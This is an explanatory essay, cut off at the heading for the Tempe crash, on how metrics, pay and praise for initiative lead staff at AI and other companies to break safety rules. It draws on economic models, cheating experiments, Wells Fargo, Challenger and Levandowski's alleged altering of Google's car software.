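# How Incentives and Metrics in AI Organisations Lead Staff to Take Unauthorised High-Risk Actions

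## What an unauthorised high-risk action is, and two ways to explain one

People who work for companies that build AI systems sometimes take risky actions that nobody with authority approved. One common way to explain such an action is to look for the person who ordered it or knowingly took it. Another is to look at what the employer measured, paid for, praised and tolerated.

An invented case shows why people disagree about how to explain these actions. An engineer must put a new chatbot through a safety review before its public launch. The review takes four days, and the launch is in two. She marks the review as complete in the release software, the chatbot launches on time, and nothing bad happens. At the next team meeting her manager, who knows what she did, thanks her for saving the date. She broke a rule, but her colleagues have also learned that saving a launch date earns thanks in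 that team.

A few technical terms come up in almost every real case. A model is the trained software at the core of an AI product. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes models as the engine of an AI system, which adds parts such as a user interface or a content filter. Chatbots run on large language models, which take in and produce text in tokens, often a word or part of a word. Companies bill customers by the token, and an employer can count tokens to see how much AI its staff use. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before each conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Anyone with access can rewrite it in minutes, which changes how a live chatbot answers everybody without retraining the model.

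The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can carry out complex tasks, use tools and act on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or taking actions on the web, with little or no human oversight. It defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts. A safety evaluation is meant to find out whether the system could do harm.

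### What counts as unauthorised, and what counts as high-risk

An action by staff is unauthorised if a rule forbade it, or if it needed an approval that nobody with authority gave. Four situations can look much the same to an outsider, but only two of them clearly fit this definition.

The clearest kind of unauthorised action is knowingly breaking a rule, as when an engineer skips a review she knows is compulsory. It is also unauthorised to act without seeking a required approval, as when an employee changes the system prompt without asking a second person to sign off. Cases where nobody had written a rule are less clear. If a company has never settled who may edit the system prompt, an edit can be foolish and even dangerous, but the employee has not defied anyone, and the fault lies largely with whoever should have written the rule. If executives with the power to decide cut a review from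 a month to a week, knowing what they are giving up, their decision is authorised, though it may be worse than anything the engineer did, and the staff who run the shorter review are doing what they were told.

The engineer still acted without authorisation. Her manager thanked her afterwards but had no power to waive the review, so the thanks do not count as approval. They are evidence of something else, which matters a lot in the incentive account.

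Real breaches don't fit neatly into four categories. *Meeting Expectations* (Hudson, Vuijk and colleagues, 2008) sorts rule-breaking in hazardous industries, mainly oil and gas, into six kinds. In two of them, the worker breaks the rule unintentionally, having misunderstood the procedure or never heard of it. In the other four, the worker breaks it knowingly, because the job can't be done within the rules, because a short cut helps the company, because it helps only the worker, or because the situation is so unusual that the procedure no longer seems to apply. A breach by someone who had never heard of the rule is still technically unauthorised, but Hudson and colleagues place the responsibility on the more senior people who should have made the rule known.

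An unauthorised action can be the right one. Some survivors of the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform fire lived because they broke procedure and jumped into the sea instead of waiting at their muster stations. In *Rationalizing Violation*, Busby and Iszatt-White describe the research literature as sharply divided on whether breaking safety rules is a dangerous disorder or a reasonable way of getting by.

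A high-risk action is one that could seriously harm the public, users or the organisation, whether or not it did. This definition ignores the outcome for two reasons. The first comes from David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who helped to bring "just culture" into American hospitals, an effort to get staff to report mistakes while still holding them to account for bad choices. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he argues that people should answer for the risks they choose to take, and he criticises hospitals that worked on the principle of "no harm, no foul". The second is that most breaches do no damage, so anyone who waits for harm will miss nearly all of the conduct that leads to it. Hudson and colleagues cite a study of errors on the flight decks of US airlines in which deliberate rule-breaking made up 54 per cent of all errors, but only 2 per cent of those breaches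 had consequences worth recording.

### The individual account

An individual account traces the act to the choice, motive or error of a responsible principal, which means an identifiable person who ordered the act or did it knowingly. ("Principal" does not have its economic sense of employer here.)

The best argument for explaining an unauthorised action by a person's character is that colleagues in the same situation did not take it. Suppose two hundred engineers had the same deadline and bonus scheme, and only one skipped the review. The deadline alone cannot explain why that engineer did so. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Bad Apples or Bad Leaders?* reports that employees low in conscientiousness and agreeableness are more prone to misconduct at work, as are those with marked narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism. It adds that research on personality leaves out what leaders do,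 so the finding shows that character matters but gives little indication of how much.

The argument is stronger for AI companies, because one person with the right access can do a great deal. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) make a related point in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. When many research teams could release something dangerous, the least cautious team may decide the outcome for everyone, even if all the others would have held back.

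If the individual account is right, the act should stand out from what colleagues were doing. The person will often have had a private motive or a history of misconduct, and will have tended to hide the act from superiors. Above all, removing the person should end the problem.

### The incentive account

An incentive account traces the act to what the organisation measured, rewarded, praised or tolerated. Much of the measuring takes the form of metrics, numbers used to judge people, teams or products, such as the count of changes shipped. (How such numbers and rewards work on people, and what experiments have found, is a subject of its own.)

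In *Human error*, the classic statement of the distinction, the psychologist James Reason (2000) contrasted a "person approach", which blames unsafe acts on carelessness, poor motivation or recklessness, with a "system approach", which attributes them to working conditions such as time pressure, understaffing and unworkable procedures. He compared unsafe acts to mosquitoes, which can be swatted one at a time but keep coming until somebody drains the swamp. He favoured the system approach because it is often the best people who make the worst mistakes, and because the same circumstances repeatedly provoke similar errors, whoever is involved.

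Reason was writing mainly about error, but skipping a review can be deliberate. Hudson and colleagues extend his argument to deliberate breaches. They cite a study of British railway shunters which found that most violations were attempts to get the job done, by people who thought the railway wanted them to work quickly. They also report a survey of North Sea offshore staff in which four factors accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in how much rule-breaking people admitted to: expecting to have to bend rules, feeling competent enough to work without them, seeing an opportunity to break them, and poor planning of the work. People's answers about whether they intended to break rules had no predictive value.

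That 64 per cent is impressive, but it does not measure only the organisation, because feeling competent enough to do without the procedure is at least partly a fact about the person. Hudson and colleagues reply that the industry recruits for exactly this trait, since its job advertisements ask for skill, independence and initiative. Employers who hire people for their readiness to act alone therefore have some part in the actions those people take.

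Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply this way of thinking to AI developers. They describe companies whose targets reward releases and growth, whose safety reviewers have no veto, and whose staff learn to keep bad news to themselves. They also point to the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept rule-breaking because earlier breaches did no visible harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term in her study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Their evidence comes mostly from older disasters in other industries, so their account of AI companies is a well-informed hypothesis that still needs to be tested against cases at those companies.

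The incentive account leads to the opposite predictions from the individual account. Colleagues under the same pressure should be doing the same thing fairly openly, and their superiors should either know about it or avoid finding out. Breaches should become more common when deadlines tighten and less common when the metric changes. After the company removes the person who committed a breach, someone else should commit the same one.

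The case of BP's Texas City refinery bears on that last prediction. After two major accidents there in spring 2004, managers stepped up punishment for wilful breaches to create what they called a "culture of discipline". The refinery exploded in 2005, and workers told investigators that people had commonly not followed the procedures. Hudson and colleagues conclude that the punishments did not have the desired effect. However, they were proposing their own scheme to replace the one used at Texas City, and a year is a short time to change a refinery. The case is therefore evidence against relying on punishment, but it does not show that punishment never works.

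### When both are true

The two accounts, often presented as rivals, conflict about remedies but not necessarily about causes. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010) statistically pooled more than thirty years of research on unethical decisions at work. It covered the person's character, the nature of the issue and the organisation's environment, and found that unethical choices depend on many factors at once.

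If each of five hundred engineers has a level of pressure at which they would skip the review, the one with the lowest level will skip it first as deadlines tighten. Investigators will then correctly find that this engineer is unusually impatient. Dismissing the engineer solves the problem if the next person's level is far higher, but if a hundred others are just behind, it only delays the next skipped review by a few weeks. The dispute between the two explanations is therefore partly a factual one about how close the rest of the staff were to doing the same.

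Hudson and colleagues retell a pilot's case that involves both causes. Lieutenant Colonel Bud Holland crashed a B-52 bomber in front of onlookers while flying a dangerous manoeuvre at very low altitude. He was reckless for his own satisfaction, and his superior officers had condoned such flying as a sign of "the right stuff".

To explain what someone did is not to excuse it. The engineer could have asked for two more days, and the praise that waited for her does not alter that. Marx, who wants hospitals to repair their systems, still insists that individuals answer for their choices. Nor does her guilt clear her manager. (What the law makes of each of them is a separate matter.)

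### The five questions

Asking five questions about every case helps to tell the accounts apart: Did the person know of a rule? Did anyone in authority order or tolerate the act? Was it rewarded? Did others do it? Did it happen again after a fix?

Knowledge of a rule is, in principle, the easiest to document. The best evidence is the policy as it stood on the day, along with training records, messages in which the person mentions the rule, and signs of concealment. If no rule existed, the act may not have been unauthorised. Whether a rule was broken can remain disputed even in famous cases. Reason wrote that the operators at Chernobyl violated plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another, but Kroll and colleagues write that the investigation found no departure from procedure by the operators.

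The relevant evidence of whether an action was ordered or tolerated is instructions, approval logs and proof that supervisors had seen the same thing before. If the action was ordered, the responsible principal is someone higher in the hierarchy. Toleration is harder to establish because a supervisor who says nothing leaves no record. Hudson and colleagues suggest that managers of a workforce that regularly breaks rules either know and condone it or do not know because they would rather not find out, and that both cases deserve scrutiny.

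Pay terms, performance reviews, internal rankings and recorded praise can show what a company rewarded, but the dates matter. The engineer was thanked on Monday, so the thanks cannot have caused what she did the previous Friday. They could influence what her colleagues do next month, and similar thanks to someone else last year could have influenced her. A company may also reward only the result, such as an on-time launch, without anyone having wanted the short cut.

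To find out whether others did the same thing, investigators need records from other teams and a count of how many people had the same opportunity, because one breach among five people is a different finding from one among five thousand. Where records are missing, investigators can use what Hudson and colleagues call the substitution test, which asks whether an equally able and experienced colleague would have done the same in that person's place. The answer is a judgement influenced by hindsight. A "yes" does not always protect the person from discipline. ECRI's *The differences between human error, at-risk behavior, and reckless behavior* notes that employers frequently discipline people for knowing breaches that were widespread.

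Whether the action recurs after a dismissal is the sharpest test, but also the easiest to misread. Companies that dismiss someone usually tighten their controls in the same week, so if nothing further happens, the new controls may be the reason rather than the dismissal. Rare breaches also take years to test for. If a certain kind of breach occurs on average once in two years, each independent of the last, the chance of a clean first year is e^(−0.5), about 61 per cent, even if the dismissal changed nothing. The chance of no breach falls to 5 per cent only over six years. A repeat by a different person under the same incentives is much more informative than the absence of one, though that person could also be a bad hire.

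### The bias of the sources

Nearly everyone who describes these events stands to gain from one of the two explanations. A company that can blame one person diverts attention from its methods and managers. Reason observed that separating a person's unsafe act from any institutional responsibility clearly serves managers' interests and, at least in Britain, is legally more convenient. Dismissed staff have the opposite interest, since blaming a bad culture or a vengeful employer makes them look better than admitting they broke a rule.

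OpenAI and three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 gave conflicting explanations for the dismissals. OpenAI said that the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the researchers called these reasons pretexts and said the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no more specific reason, so outsiders have only the accounts of two interested parties and no document to check them against.

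Anonymous interviews avoid some of this, since the speaker gains no public credit, but they are hard to check. In 2024 three unnamed OpenAI employees told the Washington Post that the company had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests to meet a launch date. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners", according to Ayag's *GPT-4o launched with rushed safety tests, OpenAI employees say*. A reader cannot tell what the three employees saw for themselves, or whether they had fallen out with anyone.

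Scholars also tend to favour one account, usually the incentive one. Sidney Dekker, a professor of safety science, says in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Sidney Dekker, MA, MSc, PhD* (2013) that treating human error as an organisational problem had been the orthodoxy of his field for at least twenty years. Kroll and colleagues start from the presumption that people who run a system are acting in good faith. That is a sensible working rule for an engineer but a poor one for deciding whether somebody acted in bad faith. Dekker warns that any scheme for sorting conduct into acceptable and unacceptable needs a person to do the sorting, and that it matters who that person is. He cites research in American hospitals in which doctors typically found the results just and nurses typically did not.

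These problems affect some evidence less. Records made before anyone knew there would be a dispute are stronger evidence than statements made afterwards. Admissions that hurt the speaker are also stronger, such as a company conceding that its review process failed or a former employee conceding that she knew the rule.

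## How metrics, pay and praise for initiative can lead people to break rules

If the engineer who marked her safety review as complete had earned a bonus for every change she shipped, each hour she spent on the review would have reduced her pay. She would have had a reason to skip it without anyone at her company asking her to. Economists and psychologists have studied this effect for decades, mostly outside the AI industry, and they disagree about how strong it is.

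### When employers pay for what they can count

*On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, a 1975 article by the management scholar Steven Kerr, describes the mistake of rewarding one behaviour while hoping for another. For example, a university that hopes for good teaching but awards tenure mainly for published articles will get more articles rather than better teaching.

Charles Goodhart, chief adviser to the Bank of England, noticed something similar in monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. McIntyre (2000) credits the more general version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about audits of British universities. The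 number of changes an engineer ships may be a fair guide to her usefulness as long as nothing depends on it, but once her employer pays by the change, she can split one change into three. Some technology companies have ranked staff by the number of AI tokens they use, which is even less closely related to useful work.

People can also adjust the measure itself. Kroll and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test, found that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates, and then changed core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that destroyed the bank.

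Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the problem a mathematical form. (The "principal" in their title is the employer.) Their employee has several tasks and decides how much effort to give each of them. For an engineer with two tasks, let t₁ be her effort on writing changes and t₂ her effort on checking them. Her pay is a fixed sum plus a rate for each result that the employer measures:

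w = β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

Each measured result, x₁ or x₂, is what her effort produces plus some random error. She chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise her expected pay minus C(t₁ + t₂), the personal cost of her total effort, and minus a further amount for the discomfort of an unpredictable income. If nobody can measure checking, the employer cannot pay for it, so α₂ is zero. Moving an hour from checking to writing then raises her pay and leaves C unchanged, because her total effort stays the same.

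A high α₂ is expensive if checking is measured poorly, because her income then depends on luck and the employer must pay her extra to accept the risk. When the errors in the two measures are unrelated, that extra pay is ½rα₂²σ₂², where r is her dislike of risk and σ₂² is the variance of the error in measuring her checking. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for any other task that competes with it for the employee's time. A flat wage can be best even when a good measure of one task is available.

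They also suggest that an employer split the work, so that one person does what is easy to measure and another does the rest, or restrict what people may do, because rules can replace rewards where performance is hard to assess. A compulsory safety review is one such rule. If a company requires the review but also pays staff for each change they make, the rule and the reward conflict.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model describes how workers divide their effort among tasks and does not include rule-breaking. But when an unmeasured task is compulsory, neglecting it breaks a rule. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her pupils answers to questions on state tests to improve her own performance rating.

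### What skipping a review is worth

An invented example shows how much an engineer's interests can differ from her employer's. She has ten hours and earns $100 for each change she ships. A reviewed change takes her two hours and has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing an incident, while an unreviewed change takes one hour and has a 1 per cent chance. Each incident costs her $1,000 and the firm $1 million.

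| | She reviews every change | She reviews none |
|---|---|---|
| Changes shipped | 5 | 10 |
| Her pay | $500 | $1,000 |
| Expected number of incidents | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| Her expected penalty | $5 | $100 |
| What she can expect to keep | $495 | $900 |
| The firm's expected loss from incidents | $5,000 | $100,000 |

She gains $405 by skipping reviews, and the firm's expected loss rises by $95,000. The firm also gets five extra changes, but once her extra pay is included, it comes out ahead only if they are worth more than about $19,100 each. Some launches are worth far more than that to a company, which may be why managers who write the rule don't always mind when someone breaks it.

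The firm could raise the penalty. If P is what an incident costs her, she can expect to keep 500 − 0.005P with reviews and 1,000 − 0.1P without. Skipping reviews leaves her worse off once P exceeds about $5,263. If the firm traces only one incident in ten to the person responsible, the penalty has to be ten times as large, about $52,630. Few employers could take that much from a salary.

It is cheaper for the firm to pay only for reviewed changes. An engineer who skips every review then earns nothing and faces an expected penalty of $100, while one who reviews everything still keeps $495. Even without the penalty, engineers would have no financial motive to skip reviews.

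This works only if the firm knows that the review took place. An engineer who can tick the box herself gets paid whether or not she did the review, so she again chooses between $900 for skipping and $495 for reviewing. Suppose the firm then checks changes at random and withholds the $100 for each false tick it finds. If it finds a share q of them, skipping brings her 900 − 1,000q, which drops below $495 only when q exceeds about 41 per cent, and finding that many would take a lot of checking. It would be simpler to have a second person do the review for a flat wage, which is close to the division of labour that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend.

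The example also leaves out any guilt the engineer would feel about breaking the rule. The $405 comes from skipping ten reviews, which is $40.50 per review. If $40.50 wouldn't make up for the guilt of skipping a review, she will do all of them.

### Experiments on goals and cheating

*Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) reports that a target can encourage dishonesty even when no money depends on it. In each of seven rounds, 154 undergraduates had one minute to make as many words as they could from a set of seven letters. The researchers asked 57 of the students to do their best and gave another 44 a goal of nine words a round, the 90th percentile of performance in a pilot study. Both groups received a flat $10. The remaining 53 had the same goal and could keep $2 from an envelope of fourteen one-dollar bills for each round in which they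 reached it.

The students then checked their own work, with Scrabble dictionaries and plenty of time, and recorded on a separate sheet whether they had made nine valid words in each round. The experimenters left the room, and the students put their papers into sealed boxes. The students did not know that a final round had given each of them a different set of letters, which let the experimenters match every answer sheet to its workbook without learning whose it was.

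Six of the students told to do their best (10.5 per cent) claimed at least one success they had not had, compared with ten of those with only a goal (22.7 per cent) and sixteen of those with a goal and a cash reward (30.2 per cent). False claims were most common when students just missed the goal. In rounds where students had made exactly eight valid words, they claimed nine or more 15 per cent of the time if they had been told to do their best, 34 per cent if they had only a goal and 48 per cent if they had a goal and a cash reward.

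Students with a goal erred mostly in their own favour, while those without one understated their results about as often as they overstated them. Carelessness does not explain this difference, because it should have produced errors in both directions about equally. Any of the paid students could have taken the whole $14, but only one took money for a round that the answer sheet recorded as a failure, and that student took a single dollar. The others who kept money they had not earned first wrote down that they had earned it. The engineer who ticks the box before she launches is doing something similar.

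The evidence that a goal alone is enough is weaker than it looks. The difference between the unpaid students with a goal and those without one was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.048), and the more usual two-sided test would give about 0.10. The evidence for a difference between the paid group and the students with no goal is stronger. Schweitzer and colleagues found no significant additional effect from the money, but with groups of about fifty they could easily have missed one.

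More than two-thirds of the paid students never cheated. The students were anonymous, and their lies put nobody in danger. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that goals may not increase dishonesty much when other people can see what somebody has actually produced.

### The quarrel over *Goals Gone Wild*

Two of the experimenters, Ordóñez and Schweitzer, later applied the argument to companies. In *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), they and their colleagues argued that managers set specific, difficult goals far too freely and that the harm is systematic. In the early 1990s the retailer Sears gave its car-repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, and staff across the company responded by overcharging customers and doing unnecessary repairs. Its chairman later conceded that the goal-setting process had "created an environment where mistakes did occur". Staff at the disk-drive maker MiniScribe shipped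 bricks to customers to meet shipping targets.

Their account of the Ford Pinto is the closest to the engineer's story. In the late 1960s Ford's management wanted a car that weighed under 2,000 pounds, cost under $2,000 and would be on sale in 1970. Ordóñez and colleagues write that managers at many levels signed off on safety checks that nobody had carried out. One of these checks concerned the fuel tank, and the car could catch fire on impact.

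They also cite laboratory work on how goals narrow attention. In one experiment, people told to do their best with a faulty text were more likely to correct both its grammar and its content than people given an explicit goal for one or the other. In another, participants with difficult goals for both quantity and quality gave up quality. People with specific, challenging goals also chose riskier gambles than people with easy or vague ones, a finding that bears more directly on high-risk actions.

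Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the psychologists most closely associated with goal setting, replied in *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* (2009). The critics answered in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), repeating that goals, like a strong medicine, can do both good and systematic harm. In *Science and Ethics* (2009), Latham and Locke then discussed what should count as evidence against setting goals.

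The evidence on whether goals cause cheating has a gap on each side. Sears, MiniScribe and Ford are famous because things went wrong there, so these cases don't show how many companies set tough goals without a scandal. Hundreds of experiments found that goals improved performance, but hardly any gave people a chance to cheat, so they provide little evidence about cheating. The word game, which two of the four critics ran, was one of the few direct tests. Ordóñez and colleagues also accept that goals are not the only cause of misconduct. They say that lax oversight, financial rewards for hitting targets and a weak commitment to ethics make it more likely.

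### Wells Fargo's dismissals

The American bank Wells Fargo set its branch staff demanding targets for the number of accounts and other products they sold. Some staff met the targets by opening accounts that customers had not asked for, which the bank's rules forbade. The bank dismissed roughly 5,300 people for improper sales practices over about five years, but it kept setting sales targets during that time, and the misconduct continued.

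In a 2017 report on their own investigation, the bank's independent directors blamed the sales system and the pressure managers applied through it. They had an interest in the outcome, since a board looks worse when the fault is its own than when it lies in the retail division. They also held senior individuals responsible, criticising the executives who had run the system and been slow to change it.

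The dismissals are better evidence for the incentive account than the directors' opinion is. If a few dishonest people had been the whole problem, dismissing thousands of staff should have ended it. Instead, different people committed new breaches under the same targets, as the incentive account predicts. Yet most branch staff worked under those targets without losing their jobs. Some of them may have broken the rules without being caught, but character probably made some difference too.

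*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, a statistical review by Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, found that both character and workplace play a part in unethical choices. After controlling for other features of the workplace, it found no detectable effect from merely having a code of conduct, but it did find one from enforcing the code. This is awkward for companies that rely on written policies. Most of the underlying research consists of surveys and imagined scenarios, though, so it is better evidence of correlation than of cause.

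### Praise for acting without permission

Employers also reward people who act without waiting for instructions. The oil companies that Hudson and colleagues studied advertised for staff with initiative and independence, and technology companies do much the same. Scholars have described several ways this preference can lead to rule-breaking.

The management scholar Charalampos Mainemelis (2010) used the term "creative deviance" specifically for an employee continuing to work on a new idea after a manager has ordered her to stop. He traced it to a strain in organisations that encourage everyone to have ideas but have the resources to pursue only a few. Some of the people whose ideas are turned down carry on anyway. Their managers may later punish them, ignore what they did or reward them, and punishment is awkward if the idea has turned out well.

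Elizabeth Umphress and John Bingham (2011) wrote about unethical acts that people commit to help their employer, such as hiding a product's faults from customers. They argued that loyalty can make such acts easier, because people who identify strongly with an organisation, or feel they owe it something, may set aside their own standards for its sake. Some of these acts break no company rule, so they are unethical but not unauthorised. If an investigator finds no private motive, that does not show that somebody gave an order, because the employee may have thought she was helping the company.

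The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann went further and argued that organisations depend on some of what he called useful illegality, rule-breaking that they tolerate or expect because it helps get the work done. The sociologist Stefan Kühl has since developed the idea. Formal rules cannot cover every situation and sometimes contradict one another. Staff who follow every rule exactly can bring work to a standstill, which is why trade unions use working to rule as a form of protest. A manager who needs a rule bent can rarely say so, because doing so openly would amount to changing the rule. So the manager looks away and can still disown the employee if something goes wrong.

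These arguments are theoretical, and none of them shows how often praise for initiative leads to dangerous conduct. But a simple calculation suggests why the risk is easy to miss. In the invented example, skipping a review has a 1 per cent chance of causing an incident. If a manager thanks everyone who saves a deadline this way and severely punishes anyone whose short cut causes an incident, colleagues will see about ninety-nine people thanked for each one punished, even though the manager may sincerely believe that he is strict about reviews.

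### How a breach comes to seem normal

Clean results also change what people believe about the danger. A team that ships a hundred unreviewed changes without an incident will feel it has had a hundred successes, and may conclude that reviews add nothing. Suppose each reviewed change carries a 0.1 per cent risk of an incident. If skipping review is equally safe, the chance of a hundred changes without an incident is about 90 per cent. If skipping review raises the risk to 1 per cent, the chance is still about 37 per cent. The clean run therefore favours the belief that skipping is safe by only about two and a half to one, which is weak support for a decision that could multiply the risk by ten.

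In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan traced the normalisation of deviance through a series of space shuttle flights. Challenger broke apart soon after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in the cold. Engineers had found damage to the seals after earlier flights. Each time, the shuttle had returned safely and they had judged the damage an acceptable risk, until they came to expect damage that nobody had originally expected. Kroll and colleagues recount that a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching below the temperatures for which the rockets were designed, but that pressure at both NASA and its contractor kept the warnings from prevailing.

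Vaughan found that the managers who approved the launch were following NASA's procedures. She did not find that they had knowingly broken the rules. Many people who use her term overlook this, though it is one of her main findings. By the definition used here, the launch was a high-risk action but not an unauthorised one. The deviance was the gap between what NASA had come to accept and what an outsider would have thought safe.

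Challenger is therefore good evidence that a group of competent people can get used to a danger, but weaker evidence that they will go on to defy a rule. The same process could plausibly weaken rules too, since a rule that people have broken fifty times without visible harm begins to look like a formality. But investigators usually diagnose normalisation after a disaster, when they know which of the accepted anomalies was the fatal one. Organisations also accept many anomalies that are harmless, and those are rarely studied.

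### How much of this applies to AI developers

Kroll and colleagues list incentives among the lessons that AI companies have failed to learn from older disasters. They criticise OKRs ("objectives and key results", a common way of setting measurable targets) and say that shipping a product takes precedence over reducing its risks. They also describe risk management that has become an end in itself, so that staff complete the assessment without making anything safer. The result is the same as when staff falsely tick off a check, though here they may do all the paperwork honestly.

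Kroll and colleagues list haste separately, though it often comes from the same targets. Before the Chernobyl disaster, operators delayed a safety test by many hours so the plant could keep supplying power to factories trying to meet end-of-quarter production quotas. The delay left the test to a late shift who did not recognise how hazardous the reactor had become. Kroll and colleagues see a parallel in AI companies that talk of a race, release products in rapid succession and let customers build on test versions as if they were finished.

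Kroll and colleagues offer no figures on how AI companies write their targets, but *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) provides a little direct evidence from practitioners. It draws on interviews with eight people, mostly in industry or consulting, about how engineers look for ways an AI system could do harm. Formal methods were used mainly in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. Elsewhere, companies often gave staff no reason to do the work, which takes time, and some had discouraged it because a company that has looked for a hazard can be blamed for knowing about it.

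Eight interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, and the industry has changed a great deal since they took place in 2022. The difficulty of getting them is also informative, because Martelaro and colleagues had approached 37 people, largely through personal connections, and two of those who agreed asked to see the questions first so that they could get approval to discuss the subject.

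One interviewee had worked at a company that gave a bonus to any employee who had reported a possible failure that later occurred. Unlike most schemes, this rewards people for speaking up, but an employee whose warning leads a colleague to fix the fault earns nothing, because the failure never occurs.

Some of the older research applies poorly to AI companies. The students in the word game believed that nobody could check their claims, whereas an engineer's change usually leaves a trace because software tools automatically keep a history of every version. Kroll and colleagues point out that software teams record the reasons for their decisions much less carefully, if at all. An investigator at an AI company may therefore be able to establish who changed a system prompt and when, but not who agreed to the change or why.

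Wells Fargo's branch staff are also a poor match for AI researchers. They had easily measured sales targets, and many had reason to fear for their jobs. Leading AI experts are in such demand that they can choose their employer, as Kroll and colleagues note, so the threat of dismissal should matter less to them. They may care more about seeing their own work released. Researchers also often help set their own goals, whereas Schweitzer and colleagues tested only goals imposed by others.

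The biggest difference is the kind of harm. Opening a false bank account is a small breach that thousands of people can commit, so the bank could at least count the cases, whereas a serious AI incident may happen once in many years and cost far more than any employee could repay. Penalties after the event deter least in such cases, because the person taking the risk will probably never face one.

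Kroll and colleagues describe one arrangement in the software industry that rewards caution. Engineers who keep large online services running often work with an error budget, an amount of failure that the company agrees in advance to accept. If a service is meant to be available 99.9 per cent of the time, the budget is the remaining 0.1 per cent, or about 43 minutes in a thirty-day month. When outages have used it up, the company can delay launches of new features. Senior managers can usually overrule the delay, but they must then go through a formal review, which is meant to make overruling unpleasant. A team therefore has its own reason to be careful, because outages could delay its next launch.

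The error budget works partly because outages cost the company money, which gives its leaders a reason to stick to it. Kroll and colleagues think that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the pressure has to come from outside, for instance from regulators. Error budgets also depend on small failures that happen often enough to count, so a company could hardly use one for incidents it hopes never to have.

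## Uber's self-driving cars, 2016 to 2018

Companies that test self-driving cars put unfinished AI systems on public roads and rely on their own staff to prevent accidents. In 2011 a Google engineer, whom Uber later hired to run its self-driving division, reportedly altered the software of Google's test cars so he could take them where the company did not allow them. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while the employee at the wheel was streaming a television show. Federal investigators spent twenty months on the crash, so it is far better documented than the 2011 incident.

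### The engineer who changed the software

The New Yorker reported in October 2018 that Anthony Levandowski, a Google engineer, had modified the cars' software so that they could use "otherwise forbidden routes". He did this while Isaac Taylor, a Google executive, was on paternity leave. When Taylor found out, the two men shouted at each other. Levandowski said he could only show Taylor why the change was needed by taking a ride with him, and they set off in a self-driving Prius, still furious. Salon (2018) and Jalopnik's *The Engineer In The Google Vs. Uber 'Stolen Tech' Case* reprinted the main passages.

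On a freeway, the Prius boxed in a Camry that was trying to merge. A human driver could have slowed to let it in, but Google's software was not prepared for the situation. The New Yorker reported that the Camry spun out and that Taylor hurt his back when Levandowski, who was in the driver's seat, swerved to avoid a crash. Salon describes the crash as unreported.

No court has tested these claims. Slashdot's *Former Top Waymo Engineer Altered Code To Go on 'Forbidden Routes'* points out that the New Yorker relied on an anonymous source. By 2018 Levandowski had also been a central figure in a bitter lawsuit between Uber and Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, so some former colleagues had reason to think badly of him.

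Levandowski defended his approach by arguing that safety cannot be the first concern of someone whose job is to advance technology, since "it's always safer to leave the car in the driveway" (The Truth About Cars, *Freeway Spinouts and Injuries*, 2018). He has a point, because engineers learn little about difficult roads from a car that never drives on them, but other people on the freeway also bore the risk without being asked.

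It is unclear whether Levandowski acted without authorisation. He was a manager on the project, and the published accounts do not specify who could approve routes for the cars. Taylor's anger suggests that Levandowski could not approve them alone, although Taylor then got into the car.

Anthony Levandowski's later career looks like a reward for initiative. KQED reports that he was widely regarded as a star at Google. He left in 2016 to found Otto, a self-driving truck company. Within months, Uber bought Otto for roughly $680 million and put him in charge of all its self-driving work, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2017). Fortune (2019) reports that Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, had personally recruited him.

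However, he was already a gifted engineer before 2011, known for a robotic motorcycle that now belongs to the Smithsonian, and companies were competing for people with his knowledge. His success would probably have been much the same without the forbidden routes, and there is no evidence that Uber knew about them. His career does suggest that Google tolerated his behaviour. He stayed there for more than four years after a crash that happened while a fellow executive was in the car. Unless Google disciplined him privately, colleagues who knew the story could have concluded that a talented person might do such a thing and keep his job.

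Uber dismissed him in May 2017 over a different matter, the dispute with Waymo, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison for stealing trade secrets from Google (Fortune, 2020). President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. When one of Uber's cars killed someone in Tempe, Arizona, he had been gone from the company for about ten months.

### The crash in Tempe

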